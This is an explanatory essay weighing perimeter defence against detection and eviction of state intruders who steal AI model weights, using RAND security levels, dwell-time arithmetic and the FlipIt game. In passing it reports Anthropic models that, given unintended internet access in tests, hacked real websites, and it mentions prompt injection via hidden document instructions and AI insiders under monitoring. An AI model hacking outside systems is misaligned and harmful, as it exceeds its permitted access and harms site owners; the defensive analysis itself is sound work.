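# Detecting and Evicting Intruders versus Keeping Them Out: Security Priorities for AI Labs

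## What would a lab be choosing between?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train frontier models (the most capable of their time), have to guard their weights against theft, and they worry most about thieves who work for governments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, November 2026) describes the labs recruiting from American intelligence agencies, in OpenAI's case reportedly the CIA, to counter foreign spies.

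A lab can spend money and staff time on making it harder for intruders to get in, or on finding and removing those who already have. Nobody proposes doing only one of these, but people disagree about where the next dollar should go, and much of that disagreement depends on what a thief does after the first break-in.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation with long ties to national security work, explained why attackers would want a model's weights. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and the weights are the product of all that computing, data and research. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the architecture, which is the model's structure before training. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the thief may be able to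 infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's monitoring and limits on use would not apply to the stolen copy.

### One theft, step by step

Suppose a state intelligence service wants the weights of a lab's newest model. The attack begins with first entry, when the attacker gains unauthorised access to the lab's systems or recruits someone inside. The service might trick an employee out of a password, use a zero-day (a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed), tamper with equipment on its way to the lab, or pay an engineer.

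Attackers without a state's backing can sometimes gain initial access to a lab. In July 2026 the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts, as Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. The firm reached the internal codebase and submitted a harmless code change as proof. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), three people from a small company in India carried out the break-in.

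Prevention is the defence that acts at this point, and security people often call it the perimeter. Here the term covers everything that makes first entry harder, including firewalls, quick fixes for software flaws, background checks on new staff, checks on suppliers' hardware and code, and guards at the data centre.

An ordinary employee's account may open little besides email and shared documents, so the intruder now has to gain wider access by looking for passwords left in files or for a machine that other machines trust. Along the way, the intruder sets up footholds, which are ways to keep access after first entry, such as a hidden program, a stolen credential (a password or digital key) or a recruited employee. At this stage the intruder faces internal barriers such as separate networks, permissions limited to what each job needs, and a second person's approval for risky actions.

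Some thefts end at this stage and still do damage. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that in early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The intruder took details about the design of the company's technology, though apparently no training data or algorithms. Such research secrets are hard to protect. RAND points out that a model's architecture is a small piece of information that many researchers and engineers need to know, and that any of them can memorize and take with them.

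Access to the weights themselves is easier to restrict. A lab cannot keep them entirely offline, because customers expect the model to be online. But most people and programs that use a model never need to read the whole file, so the lab can keep the weights behind an interface that accepts questions and returns answers but offers no way to copy the weights. This interface is the last internal barrier, and an employee whose job includes moving weights between machines is already past it. An intelligence service that recruits such an employee goes from first entry to the weights in one step.

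The next step is exfiltration, moving the stolen data out of the lab. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and RAND says their size helps the defender because large transfers are easier to notice and stop. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, so a transfer that large becomes slow. It doesn't stop a thief who walks out with a storage drive, which is one reason physical security also matters.

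An intelligence service that has broken into a lab has a good reason to stay, because the lab is already working on the frontier model that will replace its current strongest one. An intruder who stays may also see that model well before the public does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes the company using its frontier models internally before releasing them. Some are never released. In August, Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own past research, against 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5. An intruder with a working foothold near Model 2's weights that summer would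 have been within reach of a model that no customer could buy.

Perimeter defences do little against an intruder who is already inside. The lab then has to detect the intruder through logs of who did what, alarms on odd behaviour, and people who look for intruders without waiting for an alarm. The time from an intruder's first entry to their detection is called the dwell time. Detection can stop a theft while the intruder is still searching for the weights or copying them out.

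Eviction follows detection. It means removing every foothold the intruder has, so that they would have to break in again to return. Removing every foothold is hard, and if the lab deletes a hidden program but overlooks a stolen password, the intruder can still use the password to get back in.

Two further measures do not require detecting an intruder first. A clean rebuild replaces systems with new ones made from sources known to be untampered, and a lab can do this on a schedule. Staff rotation regularly moves people between posts so that nobody keeps the same sensitive access for long. It is aimed at employees recruited by an attacker, whom a rebuild does not remove.

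The choice is between the perimeter and this second group of detection, eviction, rebuilds and rotation. Internal barriers and egress limits fall in between, because they reduce what an intruder can take but don't keep intruders out or remove them. The categories also overlap. If fewer people can access the weights, a foreign intelligence service has fewer employees worth recruiting and the lab has fewer people to watch.

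### The RAND scale

Discussions of how well a lab protects its weights nearly always use RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and a lab's level corresponds to the strongest class its protection can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker the protection should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
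| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders with no state behind them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those services |

The important division is between the levels up to SL3, which defend against criminals and lone insiders, and those from SL4 up, which defend against governments and require much stricter isolation of the weights.

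These levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them from frontier AI companies and six from government security work, and asked experts how feasible each route of attack would be for each class of attacker. Its published scores are rounded averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes. RAND calls the attacker classes thresholds along a continuum. The difference between "at SL3" and "just below SL3" therefore does not deserve much weight.

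The scale also covers only the theft of weights. RAND acknowledged that source code, training data and architecture matter too, but left them out of the study, along with the question of what to do after a model is stolen. A lab could therefore reach a high level and still lose its research secrets. Each level describes the attacker a lab can withstand, but doesn't measure how long an attacker who got through would remain inside, which the case for eviction depends on.

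### Where the labs stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). On RAND's scale, that means the companies can keep out criminal gangs but cannot count on stopping skilled government hackers.

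Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has since researched how well the two labs protect themselves, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what a defence against China requires. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the dangers the labs describe and what they spend on security. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes her as saying that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Neuberger has some connection to the scale, since RAND's study thanks her among the experts who contributed to its ideas.

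Rosen's remedies mostly strengthen the perimeter and internal barriers by isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and reducing staff access to sensitive information. Mehta adds that such measures could slow the development of new models. That risk helps explain why labs have not simply adopted them, and why labs would be interested in a cheaper or less disruptive use of the same effort.

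Anthropic disputed the ratings. According to Faisal, it objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

The objection is partly fair. Outside reviewers cannot see most of a lab's alarms and internal barriers, so they may rate the lab too low. But they also cannot see its mistakes. thezvi recalls that Anthropic had run tests in which its models had unintended access to the open internet and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI. A reviewer with full access might have rated the company higher or lower.

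Anthropic's own view on the larger question of whether it can keep out a capable state is close to that of its critics. In Faisal's summary, its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, says that its security is not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. The report describes two kinds of attacker as "out of scope" for the current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (several unknown flaws exploited in sequence). Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets that bar and that it is investing heavily to meet it.

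These safeguards are part of Anthropic's own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which combines controls against the theft of weights with measures against misuse by customers. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are levels on separate scales, despite the shared number.

"Sophisticated insider" also covers more people than the phrase suggests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has defined the term as an insider who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill or training as a spy. Critics and Anthropic staff have disagreed about how many people this includes, because cloud companies' machines also process the weights. Under any interpretation, it includes the employee a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

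Anthropic plans to work on both keeping intruders out and detecting them. thezvi lists measures that the company intends to complete before its models can greatly speed up AI research. They include "moonshot" security projects meant to hold off the best-resourced attackers in the world. They also include what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for intruders and for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. In August, thezvi judged that Anthropic was not close to completing the full list.

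## Why would one lasting intrusion change the priorities?

The case for moving money from the perimeter to detection and eviction depends on how much an intruder gains by staying. AI labs replace their strongest models every few months, and an intruder with a lasting foothold can copy each new one. The argument goes like this:

1. A determined state will get into a frontier lab eventually, however much the lab spends on keeping it out.
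2. The state will then keep its foothold for longer than one model generation lasts. (A model generation is one frontier model that replaces its predecessor as the lab's strongest.)
3. A stolen model soon loses value, so most of the thief's gain comes from the models the lab finishes later.
4. Effort spent on shortening the intruder's stay therefore prevents more loss than the same effort spent on preventing first entry.

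Whether states get in and how long they stay are empirical questions, though secrecy on both sides makes them hard to answer. The claim about lost value is only partly empirical. Researchers can measure how soon newer models overtake an old one, but whether that matters depends on what the lab fears the thief will do. The last step doesn't follow from the earlier ones alone, because it also depends on how much a given sum would shorten an intruder's stay compared with how many break-ins it would prevent.

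### "Prevention eventually fails"

The first premise is much older than frontier AI. Richard Bejtlich, a specialist in monitoring networks for intruders, wrote in a 2004 book that "prevention eventually fails", and reprinted the passage on the TaoSecurity blog in *Tao of Network Security Monitoring, Kindle Edition* (2011). Bejtlich argued that every corporate defender faces thousands of attackers, so fixing flaws and controlling access will stop some intrusions but not all of them. Bejtlich compared relying on prevention alone to believing you will never have a car accident, and argued that even careful drivers should buy insurance. For a network, the insurance is monitoring, which helps investigators work out how far an intruder has got and leaves the intruder less time to steal.

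By 2011 Bejtlich thought the idea was gaining ground. A later book, quoted in Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon*, advised companies to operate as though they were "always compromised". In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who ran the defensive arm of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had told a forum that the agency had to build its systems assuming that adversaries would get in, eWeek reported. She also said that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. This is a problem for a strategy built on detection, because better alarms might catch only the less skilled intruders. It also explains why the argument for AI labs includes clean rebuilds and staff rotation, which can remove a foothold that nobody has found.

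Microsoft called its version "assume breach". Microsoft's *Red teaming using cutting edge threat simulation* (2014) described how the company's own security experts acted as attackers to improve detection and response. In iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, a Microsoft manager named Walton said his team had been spending most of its money on preventing breaches and realised that it also had to think about what to do after one. The team started with tabletop exercises, then set one group to attack and another to defend, hoping to cut the average time to detection and recovery. Microsoft (2019) later summed up the approach by saying that attackers will find a way through the perimeter, so the company must detect them rapidly and evict them.

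The market research firm Gartner (2016) predicted that companies would spend 60% of their information security budgets on rapid detection and response by 2020, up from less than 30% in 2016. Even if this came true, it would not show that the shift in spending made anyone safer. Gartner also expected strong growth in preventive security, according to Solutions Review's *Gartner Report Outlines Increased InfoSec Spending*. Gartner (2017) called prevention "futile" unless a company tied it to detection and response, but added that this did not make prevention unimportant.

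The older doctrine was mostly that companies should add detection to the prevention they already had. The argument for AI labs goes further, giving detection priority when the two compete for money. It also relies on labs repeatedly replacing what is most worth stealing, which most companies don't do.

The "assume breach" doctrine also has a known limit. *Security at extreme scales* (Grosse, 2019) points to systems, such as components of nuclear command and the management of personal keys, where "you don't get a second chance to clean up and try again". If one stolen model could do irreparable harm, model weights belong in that category, so "assume breach" is poor guidance for protecting them.

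### Who applies the argument to AI labs?

Several people have published parts of the argument, but no one seems to have published all of it as advice to AI labs. Some who accept the first premise want more prevention.

The closest wording comes from Oldham, an industry commentator whom Techopedia quoted after a containment failure at OpenAI. Oldham argued that organisations should assume compromise from day one instead of relying on perimeter defences. But Oldham recommended layered authentication, role-based permissions, session tokens and continuous penetration testing. Most of these slow an intruder down but do little to remove one who has already got past them.

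Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs the research group Palisade, accepts almost all of the first premise. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) said that advanced state hackers can compromise almost any target but must choose carefully because of the expense. Ladish expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies. Ladish still called for SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, even though reaching it might take five years and, by Ladish's guess, about a third of a company's AI budget. Ladish was worried about catastrophic misuse of a stolen model, and a thief needs only one sufficiently capable model for that.

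*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that states are trying to place or recruit insiders at American AI companies. It recommends stricter vetting and something like government security clearances, which mostly apply before a person gets access. Anthropic's plans cover both prevention and detection.

The strongest form of the argument is therefore best treated as a position that someone could assemble from published parts, rather than as an expert consensus. The experts' preference for prevention is a reason for some caution about the last step.

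### Will a determined state get in?

Some of the best evidence comes from leaks about what states have done. Schneier (2013), in *More about the NSA's Tailored Access Operations Unit*, quotes a press account that the NSA's hacking unit gained access to 258 targets in 89 countries in the mid-2000s and ran 279 operations in 2010. These figures show how widely one agency could reach, but they omit its failures, so they don't give a success rate. They also don't show how well the targets defended themselves.

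Ladish's example of the F-35 fighter is closer to an AI lab's situation. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property, but Chinese hackers still stole many of the designs, partly by breaking into less secure companies on the project and moving from them into others. AI labs also depend on many outside suppliers. Constantin cites the chief executive of Strider, a strategic intelligence company, as saying that foreign states now target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries.

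Recruiting an employee may be easier than breaking in. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, supposes that 50 employees can read the weights and that the lab is 98% confident that each one would not steal them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98% is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that each employee decides independently. The same arithmetic also supports prevention, because limiting access to ten people would reduce the chance of a leak to about 18%.

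The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because spies try to hide their thefts. Ladish notes that most targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of hacking.

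This and the security reviews that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 make the first premise likely for a state that gives a lab top priority. They don't establish whether the state would succeed next month or several years from now. A lab that delays first entry by several years keeps several generations of models safe in the meantime.

### How long does a model generation last?

Release dates give a rough answer. In the table, the dates up to April come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. The two later ones follow from day counts in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

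| Model | Released | Days since the company's previous model |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
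| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |

The seven intervals average 59 days, about 70 for Anthropic and about 44 for OpenAI. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by 3 December, so its next interval was at most 93 days.

Sixty days is a reasonable round figure, but some of these releases were small improvements. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 156.1, a difference well within the margin of error. By that measure, a thief who already had GPT-5.3 Codex would have gained little from stealing GPT-5.4. Counting the two as one generation raises the average interval to 69 days.

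AI development can also slow. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for deployment. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. It had become concerned about the hacking abilities of its Astra model.

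Release dates also leave out internal models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, that an intruder could take. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that internal models will be especially attractive to China, partly because some will specialise in AI research.

A foothold can last longer than 60 days. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers attributed to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in a software company's updates. Nevo says investigators estimated that the hackers had about 14 months of undetected access to their chosen targets. At the labs' recent pace, that is about seven model generations. SolarWinds is famous partly because the hackers were so successful, so it shows what is possible but is weak evidence of how long intruders typically stay.

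### How quickly does a stolen model lose its value?

A thief who wants to compete with the lab gains less from a stolen model as open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, improve. Once an open-weight model matches the stolen one, the theft no longer gives the thief a better model than everyone else can get.

Raschka measured this by taking an open-weight model's score on a common index and counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. The strongest open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day after that. Other major open-weight models were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B) and 175 days (Amazon Ergo) behind at release.

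Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, though it had earlier estimated three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test more easily than to one they haven't seen, so the private tests may better indicate how useful the models are in practice.

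A stolen model's competitive edge therefore probably lasts three or four months, and perhaps as long as ten. Nevo said in 2024 that a theft might advance an attacker by years. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the current lag, at least for a country that can run the latest open-weight models.

Selling access to a stolen model would be difficult too. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the computing infrastructure to match OpenAI's prices, and that the company whose model was stolen could respond by releasing its best model. Banerjee also thinks a thief would learn little about doing AI research from the weights alone.

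In a separate report on protecting research secrets, RAND notes that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing those improvements could save a rival years of work. Unlike model weights, research secrets are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, so an intruder learns more of them the longer they stay and read. This strengthens the case for eviction even if the weights are well protected.

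The third premise is weakest when the thief wants to cause harm. Nevo agreed that a stolen model becoming outdated matters for competition between countries, but he mainly worried about someone using it to do something terrible. A model that can help with such an act can still do so after the lab has built a better one. For a lab that mainly fears misuse, most of the loss may come from the first sufficiently dangerous model stolen.

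### Counting the models

Suppose an intruder copies the lab's strongest model on arrival, and then copies each new one until the lab ends the intrusion. On average, the number of models taken is

models taken = 1 + (dwell time ÷ days between models).

The one is the model that was there when the intruder arrived, and the fraction is the number of new models expected during the stay. The formula assumes that the lab evicts the intruder as soon as it detects them. Two dwell times from recorded intrusions, 122 and 393 days, give these results:

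| Days between models | Taken in 122 days | Taken in 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (OpenAI's average) | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 60 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| 70 (Anthropic's average) | 2.7 | 6.6 |

If a lab produces a new model every 60 days, an intruder who stays 122 days gets about three models, and one who stays 393 days gets seven or eight. Cutting the stay from 393 days to 122 would save four or five models, while cutting it from 122 days to ten would save fewer than two.

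Faster detection reduces the leading "one" in the formula only if the lab catches the intruder before they reach the weights. In practice, reaching the weights takes time. If it took 30 days, the lab would lose 2.5 models during a 122-day stay, and none if it evicted the intruder within 30 days. A recruited insider who can already read the weights doesn't need that time, so they may steal the first model on the day they are recruited.

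Counting stolen models also exaggerates what the extra ones are worth to a competitor, because each new model largely replaces the last. Suppose a thief who copies a new model stays ahead of the open-weight models for 120 days. A thief who stays in the network for 393 days and copies every new model is ahead for that whole time and up to 120 days afterwards, a total of up to 513 days. That is at most a little over four times as long as a thief who takes one model and leaves, although the thief who stays has taken seven or eight times as many models.

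The formula also helps clarify what is still unknown about costs. Halving the number of successful break-ins halves the number of models stolen. Halving the length of each intrusion always prevents fewer thefts, because each intruder still steals the first model. To match halving break-ins, a lab with 393-day intrusions would have to cut them to about 166 days, and one with 122-day intrusions would have to cut them to 31. The case for eviction is therefore strongest when intruders stay for a year or more, and when hardening only delays a state that will keep trying until it gets in.

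## What do mathematical models say about entry rates and clean-up rates?

The two-state model is a simple calculation that combines how often intruders get in with how many AI models each one takes. It treats a lab as always either clean or compromised. Let U be the average time a clean lab stays clean, D the average time an intruder stays, and L the useful life of an AI model, meaning how long after its completion a copy is still worth stealing.

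Suppose that break-ins come at random, so a lab that has been clean for two years is as likely to suffer one tomorrow as a lab that evicted an intruder last week. Suppose also that intruders copy the weights as soon as they arrive, and then copy each new model as the lab finishes it. A model escapes only if the lab is clean on the day it finishes the model, which has a chance of U/(U+D), and if nobody then breaks in for L days, which has a chance of e^(−L/U). So

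chance of theft = 1 − (U ÷ (U + D)) × e^(−L/U).

A hypothetical lab goes 730 days on average without an intruder and then has one for 393 days. If a stolen copy of its model is useful for 120 days, which is roughly how long it stays ahead of open-weight models, the chance of theft is 45%. The table shows how that chance changes when the lab improves one thing at a time.

| Change | Lab clean when it finishes the model | No break-in during the next 120 days | Chance of theft |
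|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 85% | 45% |
| Half as many break-ins (U = 1,460) | 79% | 92% | 27% |
| Stays half as long (D = 197) | 79% | 85% | 33% |
| Stays of 14 days | 98% | 85% | 17% |
| Instant eviction | 100% | 85% | 15% |

Halving the entry rate and halving the time intruders stay are equally effective at raising the chance that the lab has no intruders when it finishes a model. But a lower entry rate also makes a break-in less likely during the following 120 days, and faster eviction doesn't change that likelihood. If intruders copy the weights as soon as they get in, even instant eviction leaves a 15% chance of theft.

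As with the number of models stolen, halving break-ins always helps more than halving the length of stays. In this case, the lab would have to cut stays from 393 days to 123 to get the same benefit as halving break-ins.

Where the money should go also depends on what each improvement costs, and the two costs may be very different. A lab whose intruders stay for a year probably has gaps in its logs that it could close fairly cheaply, but it might be unable to halve the success rate of a top intelligence service. At the starting values, a 1% cut in the entry rate lowers the chance of theft about one and a half times as much as a 1% cut in the length of stay. Eviction is therefore the better purchase if a 1% cut in the length of stay costs less than about two-thirds as much as a 1% cut in the entry rate.

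Prevention becomes more valuable relative to eviction as the lab gets better at eviction. Once intruders' stays are down to 14 days, cutting break-ins by 1% does nearly ten times as much good as shortening stays by 1%. A lab could therefore be right to spend on eviction first and on prevention later.

The 730-day value of U is an assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, but no theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, so there is no data for calculating a rate. The chance of theft would be 65% if U were one year and 23% if it were five years. The useful life of a stolen copy matters as much. If a copy stays dangerous for two years, the chance of theft is 76% before any improvement in security. Cutting stays to 14 days lowers it only to 64%, while halving break-ins lowers it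 to 52%.

### Finding holes before attackers do

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) similarly separates preventing a compromise from shortening it. It covers attacks on AI systems in use, such as instructions hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads, rather than break-ins at labs. The defender in the model can invest in discovery, which finds and fixes weaknesses before attackers use them, and in repair, which ends a compromise sooner. In the paper's numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten compromises without making them less likely. The 15% floor reflects the same limit.

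Majumdar and Chavan also worked out how long it takes to find the holes in a system. If the number of holes is fixed, each remaining hole has at least some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, and repairs last, the defender will eventually close them all, but this can be slow. With 1,000 holes and a 1% chance of finding each one in a weekly round, their formula gives about 19 years of testing for 95% confidence that none is left. If the system keeps growing, the defender may eventually close each hole and still have some hole open on any given day. A lab that rewrites its code daily is in that position, although Majumdar and Chavan had a different kind of hole in mind.

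The attacker in this model, unlike the one in the two-state model, sees what the defender has bought and then decides how hard to search. Repair shortens compromises, which makes attacks less rewarding, so it can discourage attackers even though it doesn't block them. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice is to pay for discovery, repair, both or neither.

### FlipIt

The best-known mathematical model of this contest is FlipIt, a game developed by researchers at RSA Laboratories, part of the security company RSA. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) aims to model attackers who repeatedly take complete control of a system without the owner noticing. *When to Reset Your Keys* (Zheng, Shroff and Mohapatra, 2016) describes the game as a response to an attack on RSA.

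An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, which could be a password, a server or a whole network. Either player can move at any time. Each move takes money or effort and gives the mover control, whoever had it before. Players can't see each other's moves, and they find out who was in control only by moving. For a lab, the attacker's move is a full break-in. The defender's move is to reset everything, for instance by reinstalling all critical servers and changing all passwords. The lab has to reset without knowing whether it has an intruder.

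Each player's score is the share of time in control minus the cost of moving. FlipIt measures that cost in time so that it can be subtracted. If controlling a lab's systems is worth $50 million a month to an attacker, a $100 million break-in counts as two months of control.

The simplest way to play is to move at regular intervals, after choosing the time of the first move at random so that the opponent can't predict the rest. Call the time between resets T, the time between break-ins A and the cost of a break-in k. Suppose the lab resets at least as often as the attacker breaks in. The chance that a break-in falls between two given resets is T/A. When one does, it comes on average halfway through, so the attacker keeps control for T/2. The attacker is therefore in control for T/(2A) of the time and pays k/A for it, which leaves

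attacker's net gain = (T/2 − k) ÷ A.

If T is less than 2k, this is negative whatever A is. The attacker spends more on each break-in than they get back before the next reset, so their best option is to stay away. Breaking in more often than the lab resets doesn't help, because the attacker would waste many of the extra break-ins on systems they already controlled.

With control worth $50 million a month, an attacker recovers the cost of a $1 million break-in after about 0.6 days of control, so the lab would have to reset everything every 1.2 days to drive the attacker away. Recovering the cost of a $100 million break-in takes two months, so a reset every four months would be enough. If each reset cost the lab $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, deterring the first attacker would take 300 resets and $3 billion a year, and deterring the second would take three resets and $30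 million.

This is the best argument against treating perimeter security and clean-up as alternative uses of the same money. A lab that makes first entry a hundred times more expensive for attackers needs only a hundredth as many resets. Without that hardening, it probably couldn't afford to reset often enough to make a difference.

### Attackers who can see the reset

These intervals are too long if the attacker knows when the lab resets, because the attacker can break in again immediately after each reset and keep control for the whole interval instead of half of it. Breaking in is then worthwhile unless T is less than k, so the intervals halve, to about 15 hours for the $1 million break-in and two months for the $100 million one.

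A lab should probably plan for this case. An intruder notices when a foothold stops working. Van Dijk and colleagues point out, for example, that someone with a stolen password can test it by trying to log in. Attackers may not need inside knowledge of the schedule. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) trained a program to play FlipIt against an opponent who moved at regular intervals. Without prior information about its opponent, the program learned to move right after each of the opponent's moves.

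Random timing helps against an attacker who can learn when the last reset happened only by breaking in again. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, where a break-in cost twice as much as a reset, a defender with completely random intervals scored 0.50 out of a possible 1, while one who waited a fixed time after each reset and then added a random delay scored 0.72. But random timing can't stop an attacker who notices immediately that they have lost access, because they can start again right away. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) analysed this case in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, where the attacker sees every reset and the defender sees nothing. They found that if the attacker's timing follows the same random pattern after each reset, the defender can do no better than to reset at regular intervals.

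### Where the two sides settle

If neither player knows the other's pace in advance, FlipIt has an equilibrium, a pair of schedules that neither side would want to change on its own. If a reset costs c and a break-in costs a larger amount k, the lab resets every 2k units of time and the attacker breaks in every 2k²/c. In an example from van Dijk and colleagues, a reset costs 1 and a break-in costs 1.5, so the lab resets every 3 units and the attacker breaks in every 4.5. The attacker is in control a third of the time, and its gain from that control only equals the cost of its break-ins.

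Doubling the cost of a break-in halves both the share of time the attacker is in control and the number of resets. If a break-in costs less than a reset, the attacker is instead in control more than half the time, and the lab spends as much on resets as it gains from them.

A lab can do better by announcing how often it will reset and sticking to it. An attacker who knows that resets will come slightly more often than once every 2k stays away, and in the example the lab's score rises from one-third to two-thirds. This is worth doing if a break-in costs at least about 54% as much as a reset.

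Sticking to the schedule may be the hard part. In *FlipLeakage*, Farhang and Grossklags (2016) studied a related game in which resets can make attacking unprofitable. Once the attacker has gone, the defender would save money by stopping the resets, but then the attacker would come back. They found no stable pair of fixed strategies in that case. A lab that had rebuilt its systems every two months for three years without finding an intruder would probably be tempted to cut the budget for rebuilds too.

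In the two-state model, by contrast, hardening and clean-up each make the other slightly less useful. Halving an intruder's stay lowers the chance of theft by 12 percentage points when the lab stays clean for two years on average, but by only 9 points when it stays clean for four. This happens because break-ins arrive at a fixed rate no matter what the attacker gains from them, whereas in FlipIt the attacker can give up. Which model is more realistic depends on the attacker. An intelligence service that could spend its money on other targets might give up on a lab that keeps evicting it, while one whose government has ordered it to get the weights might not care about the cost.

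In FlipIt, the value of control is also proportional to how long it lasts. This fits an intruder who reads a lab's messages for months, but it fits the theft of weights less well, because a thief who has copied the file keeps it after the reset. If a copy of the current model is worth $150 million and a break-in costs $100 million, the attacker makes a profit even if the lab resets everything the next day. The lab could deter this attacker only by resetting quickly enough to interrupt the theft or by making the break-in cost more than the copy is worth.

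### Protection time, detection time and reaction time

Whether a lab can interrupt a theft depends on how long the theft takes. Schwartau's (1998) rule in *Time-based security explained* is that a system is secure if its protection holds for longer than the combined time needed to detect an attack and react to it.

Schwartau explained it with a jewellery shop. Robbers can smash the window with a hammer, so it provides no protection time. The alarm goes off within a second and the police arrive two minutes later, which gives the robbers 121 seconds to take what they can. Schwartau then did the same calculation for a computer network that detects an attack in 10 seconds. It takes two minutes to alert someone, five for that person to reach a place where they can act, and two to fix the problem. The intruder has 9 minutes and 10 seconds, and the company has to ask how much damage they could do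 in that time.

In a lab, the protection time runs from first entry until the last of the weights have left. Internal barriers and egress limits both lengthen it.

Suppose again that an intruder needs 30 days to reach the weights. If stays average 14 days and the lab is equally likely to evict an intruder on any day, about 12% of intruders will last that long. In the two-state model, this delay lowers the chance of theft from 17% to about 2%. The delay helps little without fast eviction, since with stays of 393 days it only lowers the chance from 45% to 42%. Fast eviction without the delay can't get the chance below 15%. A lab that wants a figure like 2% needs both, unless it can make break-ins extremely rare.

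For a recruited employee who can already read the weights, the protection time is close to zero. Schwartau's network example leaves insiders out.

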